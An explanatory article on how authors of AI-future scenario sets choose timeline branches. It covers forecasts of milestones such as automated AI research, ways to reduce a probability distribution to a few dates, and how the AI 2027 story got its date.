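# Choosing which AI timelines a set of scenarios depicts: short, medium, long and plateau

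## What are timeline branches, and why must scenario authors choose among them?

An AI timeline is the length of time until artificial intelligence reaches a stated milestone, such as the ability to carry out AI research without human help. Nobody knows how long that will take, so careful forecasters use a timeline distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible year of arrival and to the possibility that the milestone is never reached. A distribution does not describe events, however, and people who have to prepare for advanced AI usually want to know what might happen as well as when. They therefore turn to scenarios, which describe how the future might unfold, including what particular actors do and in what order. A scenario set consists of two or more detailed futures presented together for comparison, and each of these futures is a branch.

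A timeline branch differs from the other branches in its arrival date or pace of progress. Short timelines put arrival within about 5 years of publication, medium timelines at 5 to 15 years and long timelines later than that, although authors use different cutoffs. A set can also include a plateau, a future in which capabilities largely stop rising for the rest of the period considered. Scenarios can also branch without differing in timing. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a single story two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race", which follow from roughly the same premises.

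A probability distribution can cover fifty years as easily as five, but each branch has to be written separately. The *AI 2027* team wrote their story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. Authors also can't move a finished story to a much later date without rewriting it. A branch set in 2028 can reuse today's leading companies and most of today's heads of government, but the author of one set in 2045 must invent nearly all of them. Detail also involves a trade-off, which Lifland, who co-wrote the story, describes in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). Vague statements are more likely to be true, but gaming things out in detail yields specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even when each is unlikely. Because each branch takes a lot of work and covers only a small part of the distribution, authors have to choose which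 ones to write.

### A date means little without its milestone

Four milestones recur in this literature, and none has a settled definition.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. A more exact definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI specialists, the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record at predicting world events. It counts a system as AGI if it is commercially available, costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

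Transformative AI is defined by its effects, which are usually compared to those of the industrial revolution. A very capable system that nobody deployed would therefore not qualify.

Automated AI research has several levels, and the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, tracks two of them. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the lower one, the "automated coder", as reached once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the higher one, the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human team in the world without AI.

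Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task, but some writers use the word for less capable AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies it to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The AI Futures Project calls roughly that level "top-expert-dominating AI", and labels it "AGI" in some of its charts. One author's "AGI" date and another's "superintelligence" date may therefore refer to the same milestone, or to milestones a decade apart.

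The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows how large the gap can be. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date for AGI was 2050. These were the same experts, answering in the same three weeks of April and May 2026, and their "AI timeline" was four years or twenty-four depending on the question. The AGI date also carries a condition. It assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, and "arrives" here means that most of the panel agrees that it has. Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 comes to roughly 40%, and the unconditional median falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Medians from a panel do not multiply exactly, so this is only approximate.)

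Some disputes about timelines are about the time between two milestones. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast because evidence of AI speeding up AI research bears on when that research will be automated, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to expertise in everything else. They expect that step to wait on other things, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds two milestones to the technical ones, which are when AI has some effect in the physical world and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A policy author may care about these two far more than about any benchmark.

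### Median, mode and percentile

Forecasters usually report a distribution through a few of its points. The 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile are the dates by which the forecaster gives arrival a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The mode is the most likely year. The median and mode coincide on a symmetrical bell curve, but timeline distributions are nearly always right-skewed, with a hump in the near future and a long tail of later dates. This is partly because arrival cannot happen in the past but can be delayed almost without limit. The AI Futures Project also explained, in reply to a reader, that growth in computing power and human research labour slows over time in its model, so the same uncertainty about what AI needs covers more calendar years further ahead.

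Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the wait until AI arrives follows a lognormal curve, a standard shape for quantities that cannot be negative, with a median of 4 years and a spread parameter σ of 1. The curve is skewed, so its peak comes before the median, at the median multiplied by e^(−σ²), or about a year and a half. The most likely year of arrival is the second, with a 16% chance, yet the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 24%. There is also a 10% chance that the wait is longer than 14 years. The forecaster could truthfully say that AI will arrive "most likely in the second year from now", "in about four years" or "quite possibly not for fifteen years". If an author writes three branches, one for each of the three most likely years, they cover about 42% of the probability. The other 58% falls in years that no branch depicts, so each branch has to stand for a range of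 dates around its own.

Real forecasts can be more lopsided than this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile date for the automated coder. Lifland's dates were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070, so the first was about two and a half years before the median and the last was more than forty years after it. Kokotajlo's were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030, a much narrower range that is still skewed. Averages don't summarize such forecasts well, because a few very late dates make the average much later, and a forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no average date.

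### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

Two pieces that Patel published in November 2026 add to the current range of forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reports having previously expected superintelligence in "at least the better part of a decade" but now expecting it by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who has longer timelines.

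| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least equal to the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Erdil, in debate with Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
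| Erdil, in debate with Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 |

The medians run from the near end of "short" to well inside "long", partly because the forecasts were made at different times. The panel answered half a year before METR, an independent evaluation organisation, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI itself accounted for most of the increase. The AI Futures Project called this the biggest single reason for its November change. Three months before that change, a speed-up of that size by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the project's own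 model. The panel's late dates also deserve some discount because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months the most, and AI experts less so. Errors over eighteen months don't settle what will happen over twenty years, though, and they don't address Tadepalli's doubt about the later step.

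The November forecasts from the AI Futures Project also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They therefore don't cover a branch in which governments pause development, and scenario authors need another source for its probability.

Medians make forecasters look more sharply divided than they are. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will outperform experts before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, but according to Patel, both agreed that the difference was not huge. Someone whose median for full automation is 2040 can still think a 2028 branch is well worth writing.

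### Fixing the milestone or fixing the year

An author can turn such a spread into branches in two basic ways. In a date-based set, the author fixes the milestone and varies when it arrives. For example, automated AI research might arrive in 2028 in one branch, 2035 in another and 2050 in a third. In a horizon-based set, the author fixes a year, called the horizon year, and varies how capable AI has become by then. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, uses the horizon-based design in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which describes four scenarios for that year, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. UK government authors have also written scenarios for 2030.

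Date-based sets and sets with a fixed horizon lose different information. With a horizon of 2030, only the probability that a milestone arrives by 2030 matters, and all later arrivals go into branches where it has not yet arrived. Arrivals due in 2032 and 2070 may look similar in 2030, and a branch where progress has stalled by 2030 leaves open whether it resumes in 2031. A date-based set specifies several arrival dates, but a future with no arrival has no date, so a plateau appears only if someone remembers to add it.

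How much a scenario's horizon leaves out depends on which forecast is used. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, experts give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives before 2100, or about 20% without that condition, so most of their probability falls well after 2030. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, the most important events come before 2030, so a description of the world in that year would start after much of the change had happened.

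### What a set is for

Scenario sets serve three main purposes, and the right choice of branches varies with them.

One purpose of a scenario set is to stress-test policy. Officials want to know under which conditions a law or budget stops working, so they need branches that differ widely and strain the policy in different ways. A branch with a 10% probability can be worth including if the policy fails in it. The OECD wrote its four scenarios to inform policy decisions, and the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew on them. Mowshowitz proposes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. A scenario set needs at least two branches to test a plan for both faults.

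People also use branches to plan their own work, and then the useful branches are those that would lead to different decisions. For example, suppose a student began a four-year doctorate in September 2026. Halstead's forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, before the thesis is finished. The student needs one branch in which the coder arrives before then and one in which it does not. Arrival in 2040 or in 2055 would lead to the same choice today, so one branch can cover both. Because the student is betting on a timeline, probability matters more than it does in a stress test. So does leverage, meaning how much good the work would do if a particular timeline turned out to be correct.

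A scenario meant to warn the public may work better with a single near and plausible date than with four balanced branches, since readers who also see a 2050 branch can decide to put off worrying. Kokotajlo and colleagues name predictive accuracy as the goal of *AI 2027*, but they also hoped to "spark a broad conversation", and they tried to be as concrete as possible even though this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. However, a ministry that used such a story to stress-test a policy would have no branch in which the policy had to last fifteen years.

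## How can a spread of possible arrival dates be reduced to a few branches?

Decision analysts faced this problem long before AI forecasters did, and they use discretisation to solve it. This replaces a continuous distribution with a few points and gives each point a probability. An oil company deciding whether to drill, for example, has a continuous range of estimates for the size of a field, but its decision tree becomes unmanageable unless each uncertain quantity takes only a few values. In a scenario set, the points are the arrival dates of the branches. Discretisation methods place the points differently because each method preserves a different feature of the distribution, and the features that matter to an oil company may not matter to someone writing about AI.

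### Equal bins and their medians

The simplest method is to divide the distribution into bins of equal probability and represent each bin by its median date. With three bins, the boundaries fall at the 33rd and 67th percentiles, and the branches fall at about the 17th, 50th and 83rd.

On a plot of the chance that AI has arrived by each date, the full distribution is a smooth rising curve, and a handful of branches form a staircase that jumps at each branch's date. Kennan (2006) proved in *A Note on Discrete Approximations of Continuous Distributions* that, among staircases with n steps, the closest to the curve has equal steps at the bin medians, whether closeness means the average gap, the average squared gap or the largest gap. If unequal weights seem to improve the fit, the dates are in the wrong places. The largest gap is half a step, or 1/(2n), so three branches can misstate the chance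 of arrival by a given date by up to 17 percentage points, and five branches by up to 10.

Kennan's proof measures gaps only in probability, not in years, so a very long tail can't shift the branches towards it. The drawback is that an error of a century in the far tail matters no more than an error of a year near the median, if both involve the same amount of probability.

In January 2026, for example, Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave a 28% chance that it would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. Terms end on 20 January, so the cumulative chance is 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. Getting from 28% to the median of 50% takes 22 of the 35 points in the 2029–2033 term. If the probability is spread evenly within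 that term, the median falls 63% of the way through its four years, in late July 2031. The same arithmetic gives the other dates.

| Third | Arrival dates covered | Date of the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Before September 2029 | Around the start of 2028 |
| Middle | September 2029 to March 2034 | July 2031 |
| Late | After March 2034 | Some time after January 2037 |

The interpolated date in the middle row is about seven months later than Kokotajlo's own median, which was December 2030 according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The interpolation spreads probability evenly across the next term, but his distribution peaked in 2028 and then declined, so more of that term's probability falls near its start. The forecaster's actual percentiles are better to use when they are available.

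The date of the late branch, which carries a third of the probability, is much less certain. Only 76% of the probability falls before January 2037, so the 83rd percentile must come after that, but the figures for presidential terms don't narrow it further. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was some time after 2050. If it was only just after, and the tail thins out smoothly, the 83rd percentile falls in the early 2040s, but it would be later if the 90th percentile was much later.

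The example is also out of date. By November 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would outperform human experts before 2029 at more than 50%. The middle branch now falls in the current presidential term, where the early branch fell ten months earlier. The method is unchanged, but a set of branches should include the date of the forecast behind it.

### Three-point rules and moment matching

Decision analysts more often use fixed recipes that need only three percentiles. The extended Pearson–Tukey rule weights the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles at 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. Swanson's rule weights the 10th, 50th and 90th at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Both began as ways to estimate an average. Egon Pearson and John Tukey published theirs in 1965, and Roy Swanson proposed his in a 1972 Exxon memo on estimating average oil reserves. Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous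 Random Variables*, later suggested treating the three points as a substitute for the whole distribution.

They tested the rules on 78 beta distributions, a family of curves of many shapes, each with a minimum and a maximum. Pearson–Tukey missed the true average by 0.02% and the variance, a measure of spread, by about 0.5%. Swanson's rule missed them by 0.05% and 2.7%. Equal bins missed the variance by more than 20%, even with five bins. Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, repeated the comparison on about 2,800 shapes and again found Pearson–Tukey the best general shortcut. They advised against using bin medians to match a distribution's average and spread. Keefer (1994), in *Certainty Equivalents for Three-Point Discrete-Distribution Approximations*, used a test closer to actual decisions, the sure sum that a cautious person would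 accept in place of a gamble. Pearson–Tukey did best on that test too.

Equal bins did worse than the other two rules in these results, but the order reversed when Keefer and Bodily measured how far each rule's staircase departs from the true curve. The largest gap was 31.5 percentage points for Pearson–Tukey, 20 for Swanson's rule and 10 for five equal bins.

Both results occur because the rules choose outer points that are more extreme than the typical future each point represents. In Swanson's rule, the late point carries 30% of the weight. The median of the latest 30% of a distribution is its 85th percentile, but the rule uses the 90th. Pearson–Tukey uses even more extreme points. The rules do this because placing every point in the middle of the range it represents would make the distribution look narrower than it is. This is sensible in a calculation, but in a scenario set it produces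 a "late" story that is later than most late futures, and readers have no reason to suspect this.

In *Discrete Approximations of Probability Distributions*, Miller and Rice (1983) showed that common methods of reducing a distribution to a few points systematically underestimate its moments, which are the average of the quantity, of its square, of its cube and so on. Their alternative, moment matching, solves for the branches' dates and weights together. Each branch has a date and a weight to adjust, so n branches can satisfy 2n conditions. One condition is that the weights add up to 1, so three branches can match the first five moments exactly. For a bell curve the solution looks reasonable, with two-thirds of the weight on the median and a sixth on each side at about the 4th and 96th percentiles.

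The solution can be bizarre for timeline distributions, which are not bell curves. The lognormal forecast from the previous section has a median wait of 4 years and a spread parameter σ of 1. Its exact average wait is 6.6 years, and it gives a 41% chance of waiting more than five years. The four methods reduce this forecast as follows.

| Method | Branches, in years from now | Weights | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 5 years |
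|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal bins | 1.5, 4, 10.5 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 5.3 years | 33% |
| Swanson | 1.1, 4, 14.4 | 30%, 40%, 30% | 6.3 years | 30% |
| Pearson–Tukey | 0.8, 4, 20.7 | 18.5%, 63%, 18.5% | 6.5 years | 18.5% |
| Moment matching | 4.9, 49, 488 | 96%, 4%, 0.001% | 6.6 years | 4% |

Methods further down the table match the average more closely but represent the chance of a long wait less accurately. Moment matching reproduces the average exactly, but it requires a scenario set in the twenty-sixth century with a probability of one in a hundred thousand. It needs such a remote date because the higher moments of a skewed distribution depend almost entirely on its extreme tail.

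How much matching moments matters depends on what the branches are for. *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean* (Bickel, Lake and Lehman, 2011) takes its argument for matching moments from Smith's *Moment Methods for Decision Analysis* (1993). If the value of a decision changes smoothly with the uncertain quantity, as profit does with the size of an oil field, a polynomial can approximate it, and the average of a polynomial depends only on the moments. But a five-year research programme loses most of its value if AI arrives in year four and keeps most of it if AI arrives in year six, and a low-degree polynomial fits a jump like that badly. Bickel and colleagues also warn that points chosen to match moments may give the wrong probability of exceeding a particular value, and most people planning around AI want to know that probability.

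### Heavy tails

The good results for three-point rules also come from distributions much less skewed than most AI timelines. When Keefer and Bodily tested the rules on lognormal curves, accuracy fell quickly as the skew grew. At σ = 0.5, Pearson–Tukey underestimated the variance by 6% and Swanson's rule by 20%. At σ = 1 the shortfalls were 37% and 60%, and at σ = 1.5, where their table ends, 77% and 90%. They called it imprudent to use any three-point rule on a highly skewed distribution. Hammond and Bickel's larger test doesn't support using the rules on such distributions either, because it stopped at a skewness of 2, and a lognormal curve with σ = 1 has a skewness of about 6.

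Actual forecasts can have a larger σ than any in Keefer and Bodily's table. Comparing the wait to the 90th percentile with the wait to the median gives a rough σ for a forecast's late side. For the August 2026 forecasts of the automated coder by Lifland and colleagues, this σ is about 0.9 for Kokotajlo, 1.8 for Halstead and 2 for Lifland, and the last two are beyond the end of the table.

Swanson's rule, applied to the same forecasts, gives average arrival dates in 2028 for Kokotajlo, 2034 for Halstead and 2041 for Lifland. Lifland's average is eleven years after the median of January 2030, mostly because of a single point in October 2070. An author who followed the rule would give 30% of the weight to a story set in 2070, although Lifland gives only a 10% chance of arrival in October 2070 or later.

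Swanson's rule gives a stranger result for superintelligence. In a 2026 forecast, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for its arrival were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. For Kokotajlo's forecast, the rule would put 30% of the weight on a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2195, which alone would add about fifty years to his average wait. Pearson–Tukey would require the 95th percentile, which is later still. Nobody can write a useful scenario of 2195, and Kokotajlo probably meant only that superintelligence would take a very long time, if it came at all.

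For skewed quantities, Bickel and colleagues suggest applying Swanson's rule to the logarithm. If a wait is lognormal, its logarithm follows a bell curve, where the rule works well. The three points then give the logarithm's average and variance, which standard formulas convert into the moments of the wait. In the lognormal example, this raises the estimated average wait from 6.3 years to 6.5, against a true value of 6.6. The method works only if the wait is close to lognormal, and it improves the moments but not the branches. The scenario author still has three dates, the last of which is 14 years away and has too much weight.

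The forecaster's percentiles may also be wrong, though tests of these rules usually assume they are exact. Hammond and Bickel (2017) compared methods without that assumption in *Discretization Precision and Assessment Error*. Their earlier paper cites two studies from 1980 in which people judged the 10th and 90th percentiles more accurately than the 5th and 95th. That counts against using Pearson–Tukey for timelines, because it depends on the 95th. Even the 90th is hard to agree on. Three colleagues who share a model and evidence put it in 2030, 2050 and 2070.

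### Setting "never" aside first

If a forecast assigns any probability to "never", it has no average arrival date, so moment matching cannot be used. The three-point rules still produce points if the percentiles they need exist, but a forecast that assigns more than 10% to "never" has no 90th percentile date.

Equal bins can still be used if "never" counts as the latest possible date, but the resulting branches are too sensitive to small changes in the forecast. With three bins, the last branch sits at the 83rd percentile, so it has a date if the chance of "never" is below one in six and is "never" if the chance is above that. Raising the chance from 16% to 17% therefore takes the set from having no "never" branch to having one that stands for a third of the probability.

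The remedy follows from splitting the forecast in two. Let q be the probability of no arrival. For any quantity that depends on the arrival date, such as the value of a policy:

expected value = q × (value if AI never arrives) + (1 − q) × (average value if it does)

This equation is exact for any distribution. The first term is already a single branch with weight q, so it needs no discretisation. The second term involves a spread of dates whose probabilities, conditional on arrival, add up to 100%, so the ordinary methods apply. The author then multiplies each arrival branch's weight by (1 − q). With three equally likely bins, the arrival branches go where the original cumulative probability reaches (1 − q)/6, (1 − q)/2 and 5(1 − q)/6.

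Suppose, to invent a figure, that 10 of the 24 percentage points Kokotajlo placed after January 2037 represent AI never arriving. The set then has a no-arrival branch at 10% and three arrival branches at 30% each. The arrival branches are placed where the cumulative chance reaches 15%, 45% and 75%, which happens in late 2027, at the end of 2030 and in the autumn of 2036. The first two dates hardly change, but the last moves from the 2040s or later to 2036. The last branch no longer covers both late arrival and no arrival, and its date can now be determined from the published figures.

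The Forecasting Research Institute's survey already separates whether AGI arrives this century from when. The median expert put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%, and the survey's dates assume that it happens. Splitting that 80% into equal earlier and later halves gives two branches, each with a weight of 40%. AGI arrives in 2039, the 25th percentile of the conditional dates, in the first branch and somewhere between 2050 and 2100 in the second. A third branch, with the remaining 20%, has no AGI this century.

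Strictly, that third branch includes arrivals after 2100 as well as "never". This is useful because a tail can be heavy enough to make the average wait infinite even when arrival is certain. This happens, for example, if doubling the number of years halves the chance of a wait longer than that. Setting aside everything after a cutoff year removes both the heavy tail and "never", and dates between now and a fixed year always have a finite average and variance. The choice of cutoff is a matter of judgement, but it should be no earlier than the last date at which arrival would still affect the decisions under study. No discretisation rule can determine whether the set-aside branch should depict a very late arrival or a lasting plateau.

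The August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues leave out a deliberate slowdown, so an author who uses them should also set aside some probability for one before dividing up the rest.

A shortcut rule will fail on a forecast with one peak soon and another at "never", even if someone assigns "never" a date, such as 2200, to make the calculation possible. Hammond and Bickel found that none of the shortcuts should be used on U-shaped distributions, where probability is concentrated at both ends, and they advised care with any distribution that has more than one peak.

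### Scenario reduction

Engineers who plan under uncertainty have the same problem on a larger scale. A power grid operator must decide which plants to switch on before knowing demand, and may have to allow for many ways the day could go. Stochastic programming, the branch of mathematics that deals with such decisions, includes scenario reduction methods for choosing a few of those possibilities to represent all of them.

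*Scenario Reduction Revisited* (Rujeerapaiboon, Schindler and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic approach, which measures a reduction by multiplying the amount of probability moved by the distance it travels, summed over all the original scenarios. This total, the Wasserstein distance, is smallest when each scenario's probability goes to the nearest scenario kept. The best representative of a group of dates is its median if the measure uses distance, and its average if it uses squared distance. Unlike Kennan's measure, both versions count the years between dates, so a long tail pulls the branches towards it.

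Forward selection is a widely used procedure for this. *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (Werner, Morales and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2003 paper by Jitka Dupačová and co-authors. The procedure starts with an empty set and adds one scenario at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the total transport cost. When the set is full, it adds each rejected scenario's probability to that of the nearest chosen one.

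Kokotajlo's presidential terms are few enough to do this by hand. Let 2028, 2031, 2035 and 2045 stand for the four periods, with probabilities of 28%, 35%, 13% and 24%, and suppose there is room for two branches. The first branch is 2031, because moving all the probability to that date shifts it by 4.7 years on average, less than for any other single date. Adding 2045 cuts the average to 1.4 years, whereas adding 2028 would leave it at 3.9, so the second branch is 2045. The probability of 2028 and 2035 moves to 2031, which leaves 76% on 2031 and 24% on 2045.

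This is the best pair when distance is measured in years, but it has no branch in the current presidential term, which had more than a quarter of the probability. The procedure drops 2028 because it is only three years from 2031, and the calculation doesn't account for the election between them.

### What a reduction loses

Every reduction discards the variation within its bins. In the January example, the middle branch of July 2031 represents arrivals from September 2029 to March 2034, and its 33% is the probability of arrival at any time in that period. The probability of arrival in July 2031 itself is well under 1%, so a reader who takes 33% as the probability of the story greatly overestimates it.

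Splitting the distribution into equal thirds also leaves out the extremes. No branch falls before the 17th percentile or after the 83rd, so a third of the probability lies outside the range the branches span. This matters most in a stress test, because the omitted futures may be the ones in which the policy fails.

A larger loss comes from treating a future as only a date. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues worked out how badly a few points can represent many. Suppose 100 equally likely scenarios lie within a distance of 1 from some centre. By their measure, a single point at the centre is at most 1 away from the scenarios, and with four well-chosen points the worst case is still 0.98. They also found evidence that results close to this worst case are normal when scenarios differ in many respects at once. Three or four branches can cover a range of dates tolerably well, because dates vary along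 a single line. But futures also differ in which company leads, what governments do and how the public reacts, so a set with three arrival dates represents the spread of futures much less well than the spread of dates.

### Cutting where decisions change

Some of the lost variation does no harm, because it would not have changed what anyone did. This suggests measuring the distance between two scenarios by how much worse off people would be if they planned for the wrong one, rather than by the number of years between them. Werner and colleagues compared both kinds of measure for scheduling power plants. With their own measure, which takes the decision into account, about five scenarios gave schedules within 2.1% of the best achievable cost on a small grid and 0.4% on a large one. Commonly used measures often needed 25 scenarios or more to do as well.

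Power engineers can calculate the cost of a bad schedule, but nobody can do the same for AI policy, so these figures don't apply there. The reasoning still does, and even rough estimates of loss can change which branches are kept. Suppose a government outside the United States must decide whether to rush through an agreement on AI emergencies with the current administration. It loses 10 units if it doesn't rush the agreement and AI arrives before January 2029, and 2 units if it does and AI arrives later. Preparing for 2028 has an expected loss of 0.72 × 2, or about 1.4, and preparing for any later date has an expected loss of 0.28 × 10, or 2.8. Forward selection therefore picks 2028 first. Adding any later date then reduces the remaining loss to zero, because all the later dates call for the same decision. The same forecast that produced 2031 and 2045 now produces a branch in 2028 with 28%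 probability and a later branch with 72%.

Keefer and Bodily made a similar point in 1983. They wrote that when a decision "switches" at some critical level of the uncertain quantity, a general three-point rule may not be appropriate, so the analyst should draw the whole curve and tailor the points to the interval around that level.

For timelines, some of the switching points are known in advance, such as elections and the end of a budget period or training programme. Moving the cuts to such dates often leaves the bins nearly equal in probability. Equal thirds of Kokotajlo's January forecast divide at September 2029 and March 2034, which fall partway through two consecutive presidential terms. Cutting at January 2029 and January 2033 instead gives bins of 28%, 35% and 37%. Every arrival in the early bin then happens under the current president and every arrival in the middle bin under the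 next one, so an author can write about a particular administration without misrepresenting part of the bin.

The two principles sometimes conflict. A funder with the lognormal forecast might be choosing between a quick project, a programme that needs five years to become useful and an institution that needs fifteen. The decision changes at 5 and 15 years, so the forecast should be cut there. The three branches then hold 59%, 32% and 9% of the probability, with medians of 2.3, 7.8 and 21.4 years. They give the correct 41% chance of waiting more than five years, whereas equal thirds gave 33% and Pearson–Tukey gave 18.5%. The last branch is improbable, but it is the only one in which the institution is worth founding. These weights are probabilities, and how much attention each branch deserves also depends on leverage, which has to be calculated separately.

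The method requires the author to know whose decision the set is meant to inform. A published set has many readers, and a doctoral student, a legislature and a chip manufacturer have different switching points. For such an audience, a reasonable default is to set aside the no-arrival probability and divide the rest into equal bins, because this doesn't favour any one reader's decision. The author can also publish the forecast's percentiles so that readers can divide it to suit their own decisions.

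## Which date should a single detailed story use?

With only one branch, the equal-bin method has a single bin and places the branch at the median date. The mode is also appealing because no other year is more likely. An author who mainly wants to warn people may prefer any early date that is still plausible. *AI 2027* is the best-documented case of this choice, because its authors have explained how they chose the date and have published their forecasts ever since.

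### How *AI 2027* got its date

According to the AI Futures Project's history of its members' forecasts, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022. The story therefore matched its lead author's median when Lifland wrote the first version in early 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, mainly because of a forecasting method that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. The method estimates when AI will master a benchmark of research tasks, then adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out.

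The story stayed in 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust its figures for computing power late without changing much else, but that moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and "because it would be annoying to change".

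The story's date followed Kokotajlo's forecast rather than an average of the team's. At publication, Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, and his median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, was 2030. Alexander reported that he and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He therefore advised readers to treat the story as roughly "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about 80% of the futures the team expected. Ranked by arrival date, as elsewhere in this literature, the story falls at about the 20th percentile. The figure can only be a rough average, because the story ran about one year ahead of Kokotajlo's median and four years ahead of Lifland's.

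Alexander gave this advice on his own blog. On the scenario's website, Kokotajlo and colleagues introduced the story as "our best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to the site saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". Lifland is a little less exact, recalling that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely.

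### What a modal date tells the reader

Calling a year "the most likely" can be a weak claim because the most likely period, unlike the median, depends partly on the unit of time. Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast peaked in 2028, during the current presidential term, yet he gave that term 28% and the next one 35%. A story set in his most likely year would therefore take place under the current president, even though he thought the next term was more likely.

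The mode also moves towards the present as uncertainty grows. On a lognormal curve, the chance that AI has arrived by the modal date depends only on the spread parameter σ. It is 27% at σ = 0.6, 16% at σ = 1 and 2% at σ = 2. With a median wait of four years and σ = 2, the mode is less than four weeks away. If a forecaster is very unsure of the date, a story that uses the modal date is therefore almost certain to be too early.

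One defender of modal dates would accept them only if they fall between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles, and only if the authors are open about using them. Alexander estimated that 2027 fell within that range. The mode of a lognormal forecast is barely within it when σ = 1 and far below it when σ = 2. The defence therefore works for forecasters with fairly narrow distributions, such as Kokotajlo, but not for everyone.

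### Why a chain of likeliest steps ends too early

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time. A writer using this method asks at each point what will probably happen next and how long it will probably take. If every step takes its most likely time, the story ends too early, because a step can be slower than that by any amount but only somewhat faster. It can't take less than zero time.

Suppose a story has four steps, perhaps from today's AI to an automated coder, then to a superhuman AI researcher, then to AI that outperforms experts in every field, and then to superintelligence. Suppose also that the steps' durations are independent and lognormally distributed, each with a median of 12 months and σ = 0.6. The most likely duration of one step is 12 × e^(−0.36), or 8.4 months, so a writer who uses the most likely duration for every step has the story reach superintelligence after about 34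 months.

Each step takes 12 × e^(0.18), or 14.4 months, on average, so the four together average 57.5 months. Because the steps are independent, their variances also add, which gives the total a standard deviation of about 19 months. A lognormal curve with the same average and standard deviation closely approximates the distribution of the total, which has no simple formula.

| Way of dating the end of the story | Months from now | Chance of arrival by then |
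|---|---|---|
| Add the four step modes | 34 | 6% |
| Add the four step medians | 48 | 34% |
| Mode of the total | 49 | 37% |
| Median of the total | 55 | 50% |
| Average of the total | 57 | 56% |

The writer chose the most plausible duration for each of the four steps, and the resulting date has about a 94% chance of being too early. It is 15 months before the mode of the total and 21 months before the median. Using the median duration for each step would reduce the 21-month gap to 7 months.

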